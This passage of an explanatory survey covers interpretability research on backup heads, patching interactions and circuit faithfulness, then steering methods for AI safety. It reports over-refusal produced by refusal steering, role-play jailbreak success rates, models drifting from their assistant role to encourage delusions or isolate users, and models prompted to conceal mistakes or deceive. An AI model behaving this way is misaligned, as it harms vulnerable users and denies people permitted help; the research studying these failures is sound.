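In a rougher comparison, Wang and colleagues found that the model still did the task well when they removed any one MLP block other than the first, but failed when they removed all eleven after the first. Redundancy would explain this, but so would eleven small drops in performance that add up. To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare the drop from removing all eleven blocks with the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, as Gong and colleagues did for the name movers and their backups.

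### Why redundancy leads to wider edits

Removing the three most important heads does very little to stop GPT-2 small from naming the indirect object, because backup heads compensate. Stopping it would require removing the backups too, eleven heads in total.

The usual ranking, which orders heads by the effect of removing each one alone, doesn't help much in finding the other eight. Gong and colleagues scored rankings by the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The usual ranking scored 0.60. Ranking heads by how much the effect of removing them grew once the name movers were gone scored 0.94. Researchers who use the usual ranking may have to remove many irrelevant heads before they reach all the backups.

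Removing those extra heads can disrupt the model's predictions on unrelated text. Gong and colleagues measured this effect using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.09 after they removed the name movers and the eight known backups, 0.24 after they removed the name movers and eight random heads, and 0.47 after they removed the name movers and eight heads chosen by a gradient-based score. All three edits removed the same number of heads, so the difference came from which heads were removed.

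Redundancy can therefore help produce a peak in a combined score even though it can't reverse the target effect. Suppose a behavior has eleven interchangeable sources and each ablation slightly harms fluency. The first ten ablations only harm fluency, the eleventh also stops the behavior, and any further ones only harm fluency. The combined score therefore dips, jumps at the eleventh ablation, and then declines.

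When researchers add features instead of removing them, one feature may already produce most of the intended effect. A second, redundant feature then adds little to that effect but still moves the activations further.

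## Circuit patching: why single-component effects do not add up

Backup heads show that a component's importance depends on which other components are still working. This is a problem for circuit researchers, who usually score components one at a time and then use the scores to choose a group to keep or remove. In GPT-2 small, for example, ablating all 144 attention heads hurts performance on the indirect-object task less than ablating only the 26 heads in the published circuit.

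### From single scores to a faithfulness curve

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, turned the usual procedure into a benchmark. Researchers score every connection between two components by patching it alone or by a gradient estimate. They then keep the share k of connections with the best scores and patch all the others with activations from a corrupted prompt. If L is the logit difference, the faithfulness of the resulting circuit C is

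f(C) = (L(C) − L(∅)) / (L(full model) − L(∅))

where ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than ∅, and 1 if it matches the full model.

Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and join the points into a curve. Because k runs from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is the average faithfulness across sizes. They also calculate the average distance between the curve and 1. A high average faithfulness means the method finds components that help with the task. A small distance from 1 means the circuits behave like the full model, including the effects of components that hurt its performance on the task.

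### Why faithfulness can exceed 1

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) attributes faithfulness above 1 to opposing components, which a circuit can leave out. Suppose five connections contribute +3, +2, +1, −1 and −2 to the logit difference, and their effects add up to 3.

| Connections kept (invented example) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
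|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, most helpful first | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness, largest effects first | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

If we add the most helpful connections first, faithfulness rises to 2, then falls as we add the opposing ones. It ends at 1 because the last circuit is the full model. If we instead rank connections by the size of their effect and ignore its sign, we add helpful and opposing ones together, and faithfulness stays closer to 1.

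Real curves overshoot too. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, report both measures for the benchmark's standard selection method.

| Task and model | Average faithfulness, most helpful first | Average distance from 1, largest effects first |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 2.49 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 2.27 | 0.04 |
| Indirect object, Gemma-2 2B | 5.62 | 0.07 |
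| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.06 | 0.18 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 2B | 1.88 | 0.09 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 2B | 1.91 | 0.05 |

An average of 5.62 means that at least one of the Gemma circuits had more than five times the full model's logit difference, measured from the ablated baseline. The curve has to drop back to 1 by the time all the connections are restored. Ranking the same model's connections by absolute score gives a curve that stays within 0.07 of 1 on average, so most of the peak comes from the order in which connections are selected.

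The peak also depends on the task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) used hidden test data and reports that the same kind of ranking gave an average of 3.20 for Gemma on the indirect-object task but only 0.99 for Llama-3.1 8B on arithmetic. Elimadi's curve for the indirect-object task levelled off below 1 instead of overshooting.

A rise and fall in faithfulness doesn't by itself show that components interact, but there are signs that their individual scores don't simply add up. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the usual step-by-step selection with an optimizer that finds the set of connections with the highest total score. The sets it found had much higher totals but were hardly more faithful. The researchers attribute this to inaccurate scores. They also found that the scores of 9.1% of GPT-2's connections on the indirect-object task changed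 sign when they resampled the data.

More accurate scores for single connections don't always help either. For Qwen on the indirect-object task, Mueller and colleagues got an average distance from 1 of 0.49 when they patched each connection exactly, and 0.02 when they estimated the effects with gradients. They suggest that they used too few examples for the slow exact method, or that scoring connections separately fails to predict what happens when many change at once. The second explanation can't account for the gap on its own, because the gradient method also scores each connection separately.

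### The interaction inside a single patch

Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that even a single patch includes an interaction. As before, x is the clean prompt, x′ is the corrupted one, and m(x) is the component's output on x. Write L(x, m(x′)) for the logit difference when the model runs on x but the component's output comes from x′. Then

noising effect = L(x) − L(x, m(x′))

denoising effect = L(x′, m(x)) − L(x′)

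interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

The two effects differ only in which prompt the rest of the model is processing. A positive interaction means the component matters more when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt, and a negative one means it matters less.

Because of the residual stream, every component in a transformer has a bypass, meaning a route by which information from the prompt reaches later layers without passing through it. Call the change in the component's output δ_M and the change in the bypass δ_B. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

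|interaction| ≤ length of δ_M × length of δ_B × maximum curvature

Curvature here means how quickly the slope of the logit difference changes as the residual stream moves, and the maximum curvature is the largest value in the region between the four runs. If the later layers are linear in that region, the interaction is zero no matter how large the changes are.

Suppose the output is z − z²/4, where z is the sum of what the component and the bypass write, and the corrupted prompt changes each from 1 to 0. The denoising effect is 0.75 and the noising effect is 0.25, so the interaction is −0.5. This is the product of the two changes and the function's second derivative, 1 × 1 × (−½). If each changes only from ½ to 0, the effects are 0.44 and 0.31, and the interaction shrinks to −0.125. Halving both changes cuts the interaction to a quarter, but the denoising effect falls by less than half and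 the noising effect grows. This is one reason single-component scores can predict the effects of small joint edits well and large ones badly.

The experiments fit the bound. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues moved the outputs of six GPT-2 heads in steps from clean to corrupted, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The choice of prompts also affects how closely the noising and denoising rankings of GPT-2 small's heads agree. Their correlation is 0.996 when the corrupted prompt only changes a noun from singular to plural. For the indirect-object task, it is 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swaps the two names and 0.509 when it uses three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three unrelated names falls to 0.15.

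Some benchmarks unintentionally avoid the problem because they use small transformers that researchers compile from hand-written programs so the correct circuit is known. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such models. A method that finds the right circuit in these models could therefore still fail in a trained one.

### Ablating 26 heads or all 144

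When researchers patch a set of components together, more interactions appear. The joint effect is

joint effect = sum of the single noising effects + sum of the interactions within every group of two or more

For two components, the only interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the two single effects. Three components have four interactions, one for each pair and one for all three, and the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million.

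Nobody can measure all of these interactions separately, but their total is easy to calculate. The single noising effects that Vaidvanathan and colleagues list for the 26 heads add up to 5.66, while patching all 26 together lowers the logit difference by 4.75. The interactions inside the circuit therefore total −0.91. The single denoising effects add up to only 3.51, an underestimate.

The interaction between the circuit and the rest of the model is larger. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts and patched heads at every position with outputs from a prompt about three unrelated people.

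| Heads patched | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the effects of the two groups added up, patching all the heads would lower the logit difference by 6.19. It actually falls by 3.68, so the interaction is −2.52 (the figures are rounded). Patching the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already patched, so these heads switch from supporting the right name to supporting the wrong one. Patching all the heads did less damage than patching only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the result isn't a product of averaging.

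With all 144 heads patched as the baseline, the same numbers give a faithfulness of 0.61 for the circuit and −0.29 for the other heads. These add up to 0.32, but they would add up to 1 if the two groups did not interact.

The edit that did less damage patched everything the other one did and 118 more heads, so the total size of the edit can't explain the result. Unusual activations might explain it. Patching every head at every position puts the last position in exactly the state it has on the corrupted prompt, because the two prompts end in the same word, only attention heads bring in information from other positions, and the MLP blocks then receive the same inputs. The model therefore ends up in a natural state with little reason to prefer either of the original names. Patching only the circuit mixes activations from two runs, and the model then apparently prefers the wrong name by about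 1.1. If mixed states did the harm, we would expect this recovery after a complete replacement. The recovery doesn't show that they did, because the 118 heads could also push toward the wrong name for an ordinary reason, such as copying a name that the circuit normally suppresses.

### Which heads each ranking misses

Keeping the top 26 heads gives a different circuit depending on whether the heads are scored by noising or denoising. The table shows seven of the 26 heads, with their ranks among all 144 in brackets. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

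| Head | Type | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.58 (1) | +0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | +0.08 (12) | −0.02 (128) | −0.10 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | +1.21 (1) | +1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.02 (19) | +1.08 (2) | +1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.00 (63) | +0.54 (5) | +0.54 |
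| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | +0.37 |

Noising underestimates the importance of heads that other heads can compensate for. It ranks name mover 9.6 third from last, which would suggest that the model does better without it. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank from 4 to 12 under denoising but between 15 and 128 under noising.

Denoising misses heads that only matter in combination. Noising ranks all nine of the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads in the top 26, but denoising ranks only one of them there, head 5.5. Restoring one of these heads has almost no effect while the rest of the model runs on a prompt with no repeated name to detect.

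Most circuit searches have the first of these blind spots because noising is the default. Averages also hide how much the effects vary between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the denoising effect varies by more than its own average.

### Interactions between particular heads

The table gives each head's interaction with the rest of the model as a whole, so it doesn't show which components the head interacts with. To find out, Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched heads in pairs. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that feed it had a negative interaction, meaning that each head matters less once the other is gone, as we would expect of steps in a chain.

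The backup heads did not all respond the same way when the researchers ablated the name movers. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers had about the same effect as before. The effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. The increases for all eight backups add up to about 1.06, so more than half of the apparent backup comes from head 11.2 switching from harming the task to helping it. The negative name mover 10.7 also changed sign, from −1.25 to +0.27.

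Interactions also occur in other tasks and between other components. To continue "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", GPT-2 has to pick a number above 41. Ablating the second MLP block alone lowers its score on such prompts by 0.374, and ablating the third alone lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the separate effects, 0.891. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found that the effects of removing an attention head and an MLP block also didn't add up in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

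Gong and colleagues prove that single scores can't reliably detect backups, because a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a head that does nothing. They also prove that the change in a head's effect when a whole group is removed equals the sum of the head's interactions of every order with that group. Researchers can therefore get the total from a few extra runs per head, without testing every combination.

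As a control, Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads that matched the name movers in depth, in the damage their removal caused, and in how far it moved the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups. The ranking scored about 0.40, no better than guessing, compared with 0.94 for the name movers. The interaction therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how large an effect the edit has on the model.

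### What single patches leave open

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain geometrically why testing components one at a time can miss an interaction. Suppose head A feeds head B, and summarize their outputs by two numbers, a and b. Patching A makes B recompute its output, so in the simplest case the results fall on a line b = ma + c. Patching B leaves a at its clean value a₀. Every single patch therefore produces a point on one of two lines, and the term

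(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero on both. Two theories of the model that differ only by a multiple of this term make identical predictions for every single patch, but different ones when both heads change.

The gap grows quickly with the number of components. If the output is a cubic polynomial in two heads' outputs, it has 10 coefficients, and single patches can determine only 7 combinations of them. With five heads, there are 56 coefficients and single patches determine only 16 combinations, which leaves 71% undetermined. Real models don't follow exact lines, so single patches carry some information about the missing term, but usually not much. In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the term's mean square was over ten times larger when Kadu and colleagues patched both components together than when they patched one.

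An interaction that single patches could miss may be small. Kadu and colleagues tested whether changing an S-inhibition head alters the effect of a name mover's output on the logits. They fixed the name mover's output at one of two values so that it couldn't respond to the change. Changing the S-inhibition head altered the effect of switching between those values by only 2.62% in the median run, and a preregistered repeat on new prompts also found a small change. They treat the result as exploratory because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive. If the result holds, S-inhibition heads influence the answer mainly by changing the name movers' output, and hardly at all by changing how later layers process that output.

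### AND, OR and additive gates

Logic gates are a simpler way to describe interactions. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways components can feed into a later one. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. Suppose a gate with two inputs outputs 1 when both are clean and 0 when both are corrupted.

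| Gate | Corrupt one input | Corrupt both | Restore one input | Interaction with the rest | Interaction between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| OR | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| ADDER | −½ | −1 | +½ | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns use the formulas of Vaidvanathan and colleagues. Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate but can miss an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. Chen and colleagues therefore run a circuit search with each method. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The labels are reliable only if the two searches return about the same number of connections.

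On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, removing one OR connection had little effect. This partly follows from the method, which applies the OR label only to connections that noising missed. The known roles of the heads are better evidence. The inputs to an OR gate almost always had the same role, and the inputs to an AND gate usually had different ones.

OR gates also explain why a circuit can reproduce a behavior on its own even though removing it from the full model doesn't stop that behavior. The smallest faithful circuit needs only one input from each OR gate, so when that circuit is removed, the other inputs keep the gate working. Chen and colleagues found that removing circuits identified by combining noising and denoising did more damage than removing circuits of the same size identified by noising alone, although the two kinds were about equally faithful. The set of components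 to look for therefore depends on whether the goal is to explain a behavior or disable it.

Like redundancy, these gates can't produce a peak unless something works against the output. They also don't distinguish all the relationships in GPT-2. Duplicate-token heads and negative name movers both interact positively with the rest of the model, but their interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs.

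### When a larger circuit is sure to stay faithful

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) study when a faithful circuit stays faithful as components are added. They call a test of faithfulness monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes the test never makes it fail.

Ordinary tests don't have this property. One of their examples has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components that compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. (XOR is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.) The network combines all six with XOR, and because equal values cancel, its output is x₂. Suppose we add the components in that order and set the missing ones to zero. The circuit is faithful with one, three, five, or six components, but wrong with two or four, because it then includes only one component of a matching pair.

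Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic if it meets three conditions:

- The circuit must stay within a fixed tolerance of the full model for every input in a continuous region, and for every allowed setting of the components outside the circuit.
- The allowed settings must include all those that arise from inputs in that region.
- Any part of one allowed state, combined with the remaining part of another, must also be an allowed state.

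Under these conditions, adding a component to the circuit can't cause a new failure, because the component's own output was already among the values tested when it was outside the circuit. Once a faithfulness curve is within the tolerance, it therefore stays there as more components are added.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose we patch the missing components in the XOR network with values from another real input instead of zeros. The first component alone still passes, because the patched duplicates always match and cancel. Adding the second component breaks the circuit again, because that component's value comes from one input and its duplicate's value from another. If the test had allowed such mixtures from the start, the first component alone would have failed. Grant and colleagues found a similar requirement for patches that stay in the natural region. Real activations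 are unlikely to satisfy it, because their parts depend on one another.

Ordinary patching also doesn't meet the first condition. Researchers typically use one replacement value, such as zero or the mean, and average over a sample of prompts. In small image-recognition networks, Hadad and colleagues found that only 33% to 63% of the circuits discovered with zero or mean patching stayed faithful across a continuous range of replacement values. Their own method guaranteed faithfulness across that range for every circuit, and its circuits were about as small. But it took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit, compared with less than a second for ordinary patching, and current verification tools can't handle large language models.

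### What interaction explains

The interaction formulas measure how far effects are from adding up. They hold for any function, so they don't show the cause. Suppose that ablating A lowers a score by 1, ablating B lowers it by 1, and ablating both lowers it by 4. The joint drop is 2 more than the sum of the separate drops, so the interaction is +2. One possible cause is that B takes over some of A's work when A is missing. Alternatively, both may feed a later neuron with a curved response, which hardly changes until its input has dropped a long way. The double ablation may also create a state that later layers handle badly.

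Interference can also contribute, but only in combination with curvature. The shifts it causes in a feature's reading add up linearly, so they produce an interaction only when a nonlinear layer takes their total as input.

Separating these causes requires further experiments. Gong and colleagues held the backups at their original outputs, which measures how much of an interaction comes from heads that respond to the loss. Kadu and colleagues held the later head fixed, which isolates how the remaining layers read its output.

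Researchers can still use the formulas to test whether a decline requires an interaction. If the sum of the separate effects already rises and falls, as in the example with five connections, opposing components are enough to explain the peak. For GPT-2's heads, adding the separate effects of the two groups predicts that ablating all 144 heads will do more damage than ablating 26. It actually does less, and that reversal must come from an interaction. Researchers could run the same test on steering vectors by measuring each one alone and then all of them together at the same strengths.

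## Safety methods that rely on internal edits

Researchers have tried using internal edits to reduce bias, strengthen refusals, suppress flattery and keep a model from drifting out of its usual role. Each method helps over some range of doses. Before relying on one, a developer needs to know how wide that range is, what fails beyond it, and whether ordinary tests would reveal the failure.

### Steering against bias

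Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early systematic test, covered 29 SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, all related to social bias or political views. The researchers measured accuracy on MMLU and a set of medical questions at nine steering factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 but fell steeply outside that range, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable.

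The same range suited all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. This may be partly because the steps between the tested factors were too coarse. If the nine factors were evenly spaced, they were 5 apart, which would hide smaller differences between features.

Side effects appeared well within this range. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% but also the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by about 22%, over five times the effect of a feature for immigration itself. Accuracy tests would not have detected these shifts, which the researchers found by running every bias test on every feature.

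Amplifying either of two features gave better results: one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives. Both tended to lower bias in all nine categories tested, and the multiple-perspectives feature did so without reducing accuracy on the bias test. The labels alone weren't enough to predict which features would help, because a label describes the text that activates a feature, not the effect of amplifying it.

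### Steering toward refusal

The experiment in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* had a much narrower useful range. The researchers looked for features that were active while Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused one dangerous request, then clamped the feature that most reliably increased refusals. The model's outputs mostly began to change at clamp values above 10, and by 12 it had lost much of its general ability.

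| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU accuracy | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by 5 percentage points, but it also increased refusals of safe prompts by 28 points and lowered accuracy on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%, by 23 points. On these prompts, the safety instruction increased refusals of unsafe requests less than either clamp did, and it left accuracy almost unchanged. But on a second set of safe prompts, it raised refusals from 22% to 55%, while the stronger clamp raised them to 46%. The instruction reduced the success rate of attacks spread over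 several turns from 56% to 29%, slightly lower than the 33% with the stronger clamp.

The steered model answered more benchmark questions incorrectly, but the researchers found none that it refused to answer. On MMLU, it chose option C far too often. Amplifying a philosophy feature instead could lower accuracy even further, and the model then claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from this way of clamping rather than from anything special about refusal.

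A smaller clamp of 2.5 on Llama 3.1 8B had a similar effect. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 60% to 80%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%. This kind of accuracy loss is easy to detect with standard benchmarks, but over-refusal is easier to miss because a test has to include harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

The edit has no benefit on a safe prompt, so one proposal is to steer only when a separate classifier is unsure about the request. Some of the SAE unlearning methods also apply their edits conditionally for this reason.

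### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), finding one requires only a written description of the trait. Developers can subtract the vector while the model runs. They can also add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterward, which is called preventative steering. This is meant to reduce how much training builds the trait into the model's weights, since the edit already supplies it.

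Common benchmarks can fail to detect when steering with these vectors makes text incoherent. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward and away from six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones. Strong steering in either direction made the text incoherent, and steering toward the persona did so at lower strengths. For every persona except the one that makes things up, MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 0.5%, even when the text was already incoherent. Perplexity didn't reliably track the loss of coherence either, and scores on an instruction-following test fell only after coherence had.

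MMLU probably misses the problem because each answer is a single letter, while errors in prose can build up over hundreds of tokens. The range of −5 to 5 in Claude is based on the same kind of test, although Anthropic reports that samples of the model's writing followed a similar pattern.

Izawa and colleagues kept the text more coherent by steering only three attention heads, all in one layer, instead of the residual stream. They compared the two edits by plotting coherence against trait expression, which is fairer than comparing them at the same coefficient. They think a vector computed from the residual stream includes information unrelated to the persona, because every earlier layer has written to that stream. The comparison doesn't rule out another explanation, that the edit to three heads was smaller for the same effect on the trait.

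Text can also stay coherent while a safety behavior changes. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that teaches them to hallucinate, or make up facts, and added the hallucination vector during training at coefficients from 0 to 3. Refusals changed a great deal, while MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within any series and coherence stayed level or rose slightly.

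| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, coefficient 0 | Coefficient 3 | Hallucination score, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

In Llama, the method hardly reduced hallucination but cut the success rate of harmful requests by almost two-thirds. Some of that drop may have come from restoring refusals that training on the hallucination data had probably weakened. Without steering, harmful requests succeeded far more often after training on that data than after training on sycophancy data (61% against 8% in Llama).

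Llama's success rate also fell and then rose, from a minimum of 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25 to 22.0% at 3. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so this could be noise. With the sycophancy vector, the changes were small, and in every model at least two safety benchmarks moved in opposite directions. Several earlier studies found that steering toward a harmless goal can also weaken a model's refusals.

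For comparison, they subtracted each vector from the original models while the models were running. This reduced the trait to below 6% in every case and kept coherence above 89% in all but one. For hallucination in Llama, coherence fell to 40% at a coefficient of 3, which was safe for the other models.

Combining trait vectors can narrow the useful range further. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), simply chaining the vectors made the model incoherent before it reached the intended personality. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* found that some pairs of traits work against each other.

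### Limiting drift from the assistant role

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to keep a model in its default role as a helpful assistant. They had three open models answer questions in up to 275 other roles, such as ghost, jester and consultant. They subtracted the average activation in those roles from the average in the default role. The difference, the Assistant Axis, measures how far a model has moved from its usual character.

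In simulated conversations about coding, the models mostly stayed near the Assistant end. They drifted away from it when the user was in emotional distress or pressed the model about its consciousness. In some of these conversations, the models encouraged delusions or told isolated users that they needed nobody else.

Adding a fixed amount along the axis would push every activation, including those already in the normal range. Lu and colleagues therefore set a minimum instead, which they call activation capping. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum reading, the edit is

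h ← h + max(τ − h·v, 0) v

Suppose the minimum τ is 10 and three activations have readings of 4, 9 and 12. Capping raises the first by 6 and the second by 1, and leaves the third unchanged. Adding 6v to each would raise the readings to 10, 15 and 18. Capping several layers should also cause less build-up than adding a vector at each of them, because once one layer has raised an activation, it is already closer to the next layer's minimum.

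Capping still requires choosing how many layers to cap and where to set the minimum. It had no useful effect unless it covered several layers at once. The researchers tried capping 4, 8 and 16 layers in Qwen 3 32B, and 8, 16 and 24 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. In both models, the middle option gave the best balance between safety and ability. For the minimum, they compared four percentiles of the readings in a large set of responses and chose the 25th, which is close to the model's average reading in its default role.

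With these settings, harmful responses to prompts that use role-play to get around refusals fell by nearly 60%, and the models did about as well as before on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. But these prompts had worked 65% to 89% of the time on the three unedited models, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working. The settings were also chosen because they scored best in the search, so the gain may be smaller on new prompts. Lu and colleagues didn't test any frontier or reasoning models, and describe using such edits in production as an open challenge.

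The minimum also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately for 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish down to 0.38 for Swahili. The model's average default state was above the minimum in English, so capping would not change it, but below the minimum in all 30 other languages. A cap calibrated in English would alter the default state in each of them, and the change would be largest in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues didn't measure how this would affect the model's answers.

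Across nine languages, ordinary steering toward the Assistant end reduced clear help with harmful requests from 51% to 23%. Using each language's own axis made little difference at that strength. In this model, recalibrating the minimum may matter more than recalibrating the direction.

### When the internal measurement recovers but behavior does not

Readings along the Assistant Axis can mislead a developer about whether an edit has worked. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *CONTEXTECHO*, a study of how models change over long coding sessions. For example, a model that normally says it has no preferences might name Python as its favorite language after hours of work.

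One experiment measured how far a long session had lowered the reading at layer 32 of Qwen 3 32B, then added 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times the missing amount. The reading rose steadily toward its normal level, but the answers didn't become more like a fresh assistant's. A judge's score for this resemblance fell by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 3.

The reading had to recover because the edit adds directly to the quantity being measured. It would have risen even if the edit had no effect on the later layers. Measuring along the steered direction can therefore confirm that the code works, but it can't show whether the model behaves better.

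The fall in the judge's score is weaker evidence. Ding and colleagues report a correlation of −0.80 between the reading and the score, but they compared only four doses, including zero. If this is a rank correlation, one in six random orderings would give a correlation at least as negative. They also edited only one layer and didn't check whether the text stayed fluent. Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers for the method to work, so the failure of a single-layer edit doesn't show that the axis is useless.

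A short reminder inserted into the conversation brought the score close to its maximum in nearly every model that Ding and colleagues tested. However, the reminder stated that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and disclaiming preferences is a large part of what the judge rewarded.

### Honesty and compassion without losing coherence

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares ordinary steering with two methods that, like capping, edit only the activations that need it. The researchers used system prompts that told a model to conceal its mistakes or to dismiss people in distress, and then tried to restore honesty or compassion. They trained a classifier on activations from good and bad responses. Its boundary m splits the readings along the steering direction into an aligned side and a misaligned side. If a token's reading r is below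 m, the two methods move it by

target method: s − r

mirror method: 2α(m − r)

where s is a fixed reading well inside the aligned side. With α = 1, the second method reflects the activation to the other side of the boundary. Tokens above m stay as they are.

In Llama 3.3 70B, all three methods restored much of the lost honesty and compassion at their best settings. A small change in the layer or coefficient could ruin the result of ordinary steering, while the two selective methods worked over a wider range of settings. Ordinary steering also lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks, even at the settings the researchers had chosen.

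The target method and the mirror method differ in how far they move activations near the boundary. Suppose m is 0 and s is 3. A token with a reading of −4 moves by 7 under the target method and by 8 under the mirror method, but a token at −0.5 moves by 3.5 under the target method and by only 1 under the mirror method. In Llama, tokens from ordinary questions had readings around or below the honesty boundary, so the target method moved many of them a long way unnecessarily. Llama lost general ability under the target method and kept more of it under the mirror method.

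In five-turn conversations where a simulated user asked about a concealed failure, all three methods kept the model honest, and the judge rated all of them as coherent. But ordinary steering made the model repeat its own sentences and phrases much more, a problem that single answers had not revealed. When ordinary steering targeted compassion, the model's coherence also declined over ten turns. A judge that rates fluency and grammar can miss repetition that would annoy users.

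The honesty direction also worked outside the situations used to build it. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure, the target method raised the honesty score from 54% to 81%, and the mirror method raised it to 76%. When Llama played a party game in which two impostors deceive the other players, steering the impostors toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. These results make the case for selective steering much stronger, because the first tests used prompts that simply ordered the model to misbehave.

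### Repairing a fine-tuned model with 17 heads

The edit to three heads worked better than a broader edit to the residual stream, but in another case a wider edit worked better than editing a single direction. A researcher working alone tried to repair a version of Qwen2.5-7B that gave bad medical advice after fine-tuning. The work is exploratory, with one random seed and small sets of questions, but its controls are unusually informative.

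The repair is a form of activation patching between two models. The researcher ran the fine-tuned model and the original on the same prompt, and copied some of the original's activations into the fine-tuned one. The possible units were 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks. The search for a good set had four steps:

1. Rank all 1,008 units by how much fine-tuning changed their weights, and keep 200.
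2. Copy each one separately, and keep those that clearly shift the model toward safe answers on multiple-choice medical questions.
3. Score the remaining units on easy science questions, to catch any that damage the model's general ability.
4. Add units one at a time and rescore the whole set after each addition. Keep a unit only if the set improves and the science score stays within a limit.

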